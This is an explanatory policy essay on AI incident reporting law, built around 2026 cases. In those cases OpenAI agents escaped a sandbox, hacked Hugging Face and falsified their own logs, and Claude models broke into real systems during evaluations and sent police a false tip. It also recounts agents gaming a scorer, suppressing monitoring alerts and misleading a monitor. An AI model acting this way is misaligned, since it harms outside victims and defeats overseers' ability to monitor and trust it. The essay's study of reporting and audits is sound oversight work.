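In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased prototype could hack. Many agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked the sandbox to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes.

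OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates from the company's report. The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an internal alarm went off at OpenAI. On 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible, which it announced the next day.

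California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. All three laws share a definition of "critical safety incident" that covers four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury | No death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below this level |
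| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

Soon after the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the deception category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions, but might also have just used every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk was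 the hardest condition to meet. The breach had hurt nobody and cost little, so it fell far short of mass casualties, and most improvements in a model's abilities add some risk. Because all the conditions must be met, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

KQED reads the exception more broadly, to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. State officials reached the same overall conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

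The case for the opposite conclusion grew stronger on 26 August, when the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. According to earlier accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers but expected the automatic scorer to reject them, so they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The agents also ran a large project to falsify the logs of their own actions, as Forlini reports.

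This resolves much of the doubt about deception. Falsified logs can mislead both a scoring program and the staff who monitored the agents, though a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the agents' deception targeted only the program.

The condition about catastrophic risk is also easier to meet than it first seems. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of its developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could come about, and both happened here. The law requires an incident to demonstrate a higher risk, not to have done great damage. If it required great damage, the deception category would add almost nothing to the other three. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that, less than a month after OpenAI staff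 described the attack at a conference, the company said a coming model had reached its critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. That was a different model, so the statement is only indirect evidence about the models involved in July.

Given the August findings, the argument that OpenAI owed the state a report looks at least as good as the argument that it didn't. But a report would have added little. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, so the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure. Arnold and Llerena note that a report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

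The definition matters more for incidents that a company keeps to itself. In one such case, agents took over a German website in May. Mission Local credits Reuters with linking the incident to OpenAI, and says SB 53 didn't cover it either. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging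 Face Hack* (2026). The exception for tests would be hard to apply to agents doing ordinary internal work.

Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

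### Break-ins found in old logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In one, Claude gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations it had identified as victims, and neither had noticed anything.

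In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found the January break-in in transcripts the review had skipped. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The search found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew by then what these incidents looked like. One type of monitor it tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

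On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases, which it considered much less serious. Claude had submitted forms on real websites, run commands on a university's server and obtained public data that normally costs money. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the cases in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

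| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 12 days from the start |
| Earliest Claude break-in disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

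The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic notified them on 7 October (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*), 81 days after the tip but only nine days after discovering it. SB 53's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, so Anthropic would have met the deadline with six days to spare even if the law had covered the false tip.

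A deadline that starts at discovery therefore does not shorten the longest part of the delay, which comes before discovery. The new federal demand has the same limit, because a company can't disclose an incident it hasn't found. On the day of Anthropic's October disclosure, Trump administration officials said AI companies must notify affected parties, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission called immediate disclosure "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

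Finding such incidents takes a lot of reading. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Six of the 141,006 runs contained a break-in. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and even a random tenth of all the runs would have had only a 47% chance.

For months, Anthropic met the fourth failure condition, a declarant who has not looked, although it kept good records and evidently wanted to know. EPA's 2024 methane rule suggests one way to penalize ignorance, since a company that can't say when a leak began must assume it lasted 91 days. A comparable rule for AI could set the reporting deadline from when the incident happened, or from when a competent developer would have noticed it.

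A developer may also discover an incident and misjudge what it was. In July Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of the simulation. After more experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account. Under a law that requires a report when a model deceives its developer, a company could honestly file nothing after its first analysis and change its mind two months later.

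### Why a reporting duty can discourage testing

When a finding triggers a duty, a developer that tests less has less to report. Large developers must give California summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Because they must also publish how they assess such risks, they can't easily skip the assessment, but they can make it less thorough. Arnold and Llerena warn that laws create an incentive to do this when they attach duties to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them.

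Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. A quick test would reveal that ability 30% of the time and a thorough test 90% of the time, so the thorough test raises the chance of a finding by 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. If an early finding saves the company $150 million later, the thorough test is worth $18 million more than the quick one. But if the company must report the finding, and a report costs it $100 million in delays, that difference falls to $6 million. The reporting duty would then lead the company to choose the quick test if the thorough one costs $10 million more to run.

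As with the homeowner who never tests the cellar for radon, a higher fine for lying wouldn't help.

Companies still have reasons to look. A model that can break out of a sandbox could damage its developer's own systems, and customers want to know what they are buying. Anthropic searched its logs without any legal duty to do so and published results that embarrassed it. But when KQED reported on the breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. KQED noted that the silence of Google DeepMind, xAI and others didn't mean they had no such cases. Meta has since disclosed one too.

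The companies that disclose also attract the most scrutiny, which gives others a reason to stay quiet. Bonta's lawsuit is about OpenAI's safeguards and public statements, not its decision to publish, but a cautious lawyer at another company may still conclude that publishing is dangerous.

### Making developers look

If a rule required minimum tests, developers could no longer choose a quick assessment over a thorough one. The rule would have to specify how the tests are run as well as what they cover, such as how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has, and whether its safeguards are off. Otherwise a developer could comply by giving the model ten attempts at each task. A fixed list of tests would also go out of date. Before this summer, probably nobody would have thought to require the exercise in which Mythos 5 did harm 80% of the time.

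A duty to monitor would address the delay in discovery. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential data. The proposal would also cover models that OpenAI has not released. The request was a change of position for OpenAI, which had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024.

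Every incident in the table happened while a developer was running a test or having a model practise tasks. For the hacking tests, Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to see what the models could do. A law that only required more such tests would create more chances for a break-in. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each run that the sandbox is closed, confirm that the task has a solution, and have a monitor that can end the run. A law that set a minimum for testing would also need to set a minimum for containment of this kind.

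Arnold and Llerena also want regular reports that cover unreleased models, which are often more capable than publicly available ones and may run with fewer safeguards. They cite METR's argument that regular reports reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. The reports could also state how much the developer reviewed. "Three incidents in 141,006 runs" is more informative than "three incidents", and a developer that reviewed only 500 runs would have to explain why. To encourage honest reporting, governments could let companies combine their reports and leave out names.

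Whistleblowers can help when someone inside a company knows about an incident that the company has not disclosed. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, so some of its staff may have had something to report. SB 53 protects only some employees. Even a perfect whistleblower law would not have exposed Anthropic's January break-in before August, because apparently nobody at the company knew about it.

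### Outside audits

An auditor could check whether a developer had looked for the right capabilities and incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the audit offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | The best of current practice, proposed as the baseline for all frontier developers |
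| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 would probably have missed the break-ins in Irregular's environment, because an auditor who studies one model has little reason to ask who reads an outside testing company's logs. An AAL-2 auditor examines how the developer as a whole handles safety, and would have been more likely to find the gap in monitoring. Neither level guarantees a complete list of incidents, because the auditor still relies partly on the developer for records.

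The terms of access limited what the investigation of the Hugging Face breach could establish. OpenAI was unusually open in inviting METR and Redwood Research to investigate and giving them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. But Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but can't show what OpenAI knew in May or what it should have done about it.

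METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further, covering transcripts from outside the incident periods and letting employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. But both investigations began with the developer's consent, and a developer with more to hide could refuse.

It is reasonable to object that broader reporting duties would create too much work. Software can scan millions of transcripts, but people have to judge the alarms. By spring 2026 Anthropic's monitors were flagging flawed training tasks faster than staff could deal with them, and reviewers dismissed some real problems as false alarms. A state agency that received a report of every odd action by an agent could develop the same backlog. California's emergency office defended the narrow definition by saying that SB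 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena propose asking for a short notice first and details later, and reserving urgent deadlines for the most severe cases. This would reduce the developers' work, but the agency would still need people to read the notices.

Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic withheld the names of most organisations in its October report to protect their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material at the company's offices. A summary would then be published, and the board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report. But too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit what officials can pass on from companies' reports about internal use, because the federal government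 may be the only authority able to act on that information.

Auditors' independence is harder to secure. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one, and the Soviet whaling inspectors achieved little because their employer wanted the whales caught. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want an official body to oversee auditors, and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. They also know from their work how much an auditor's access depends on staying on good terms with the company.
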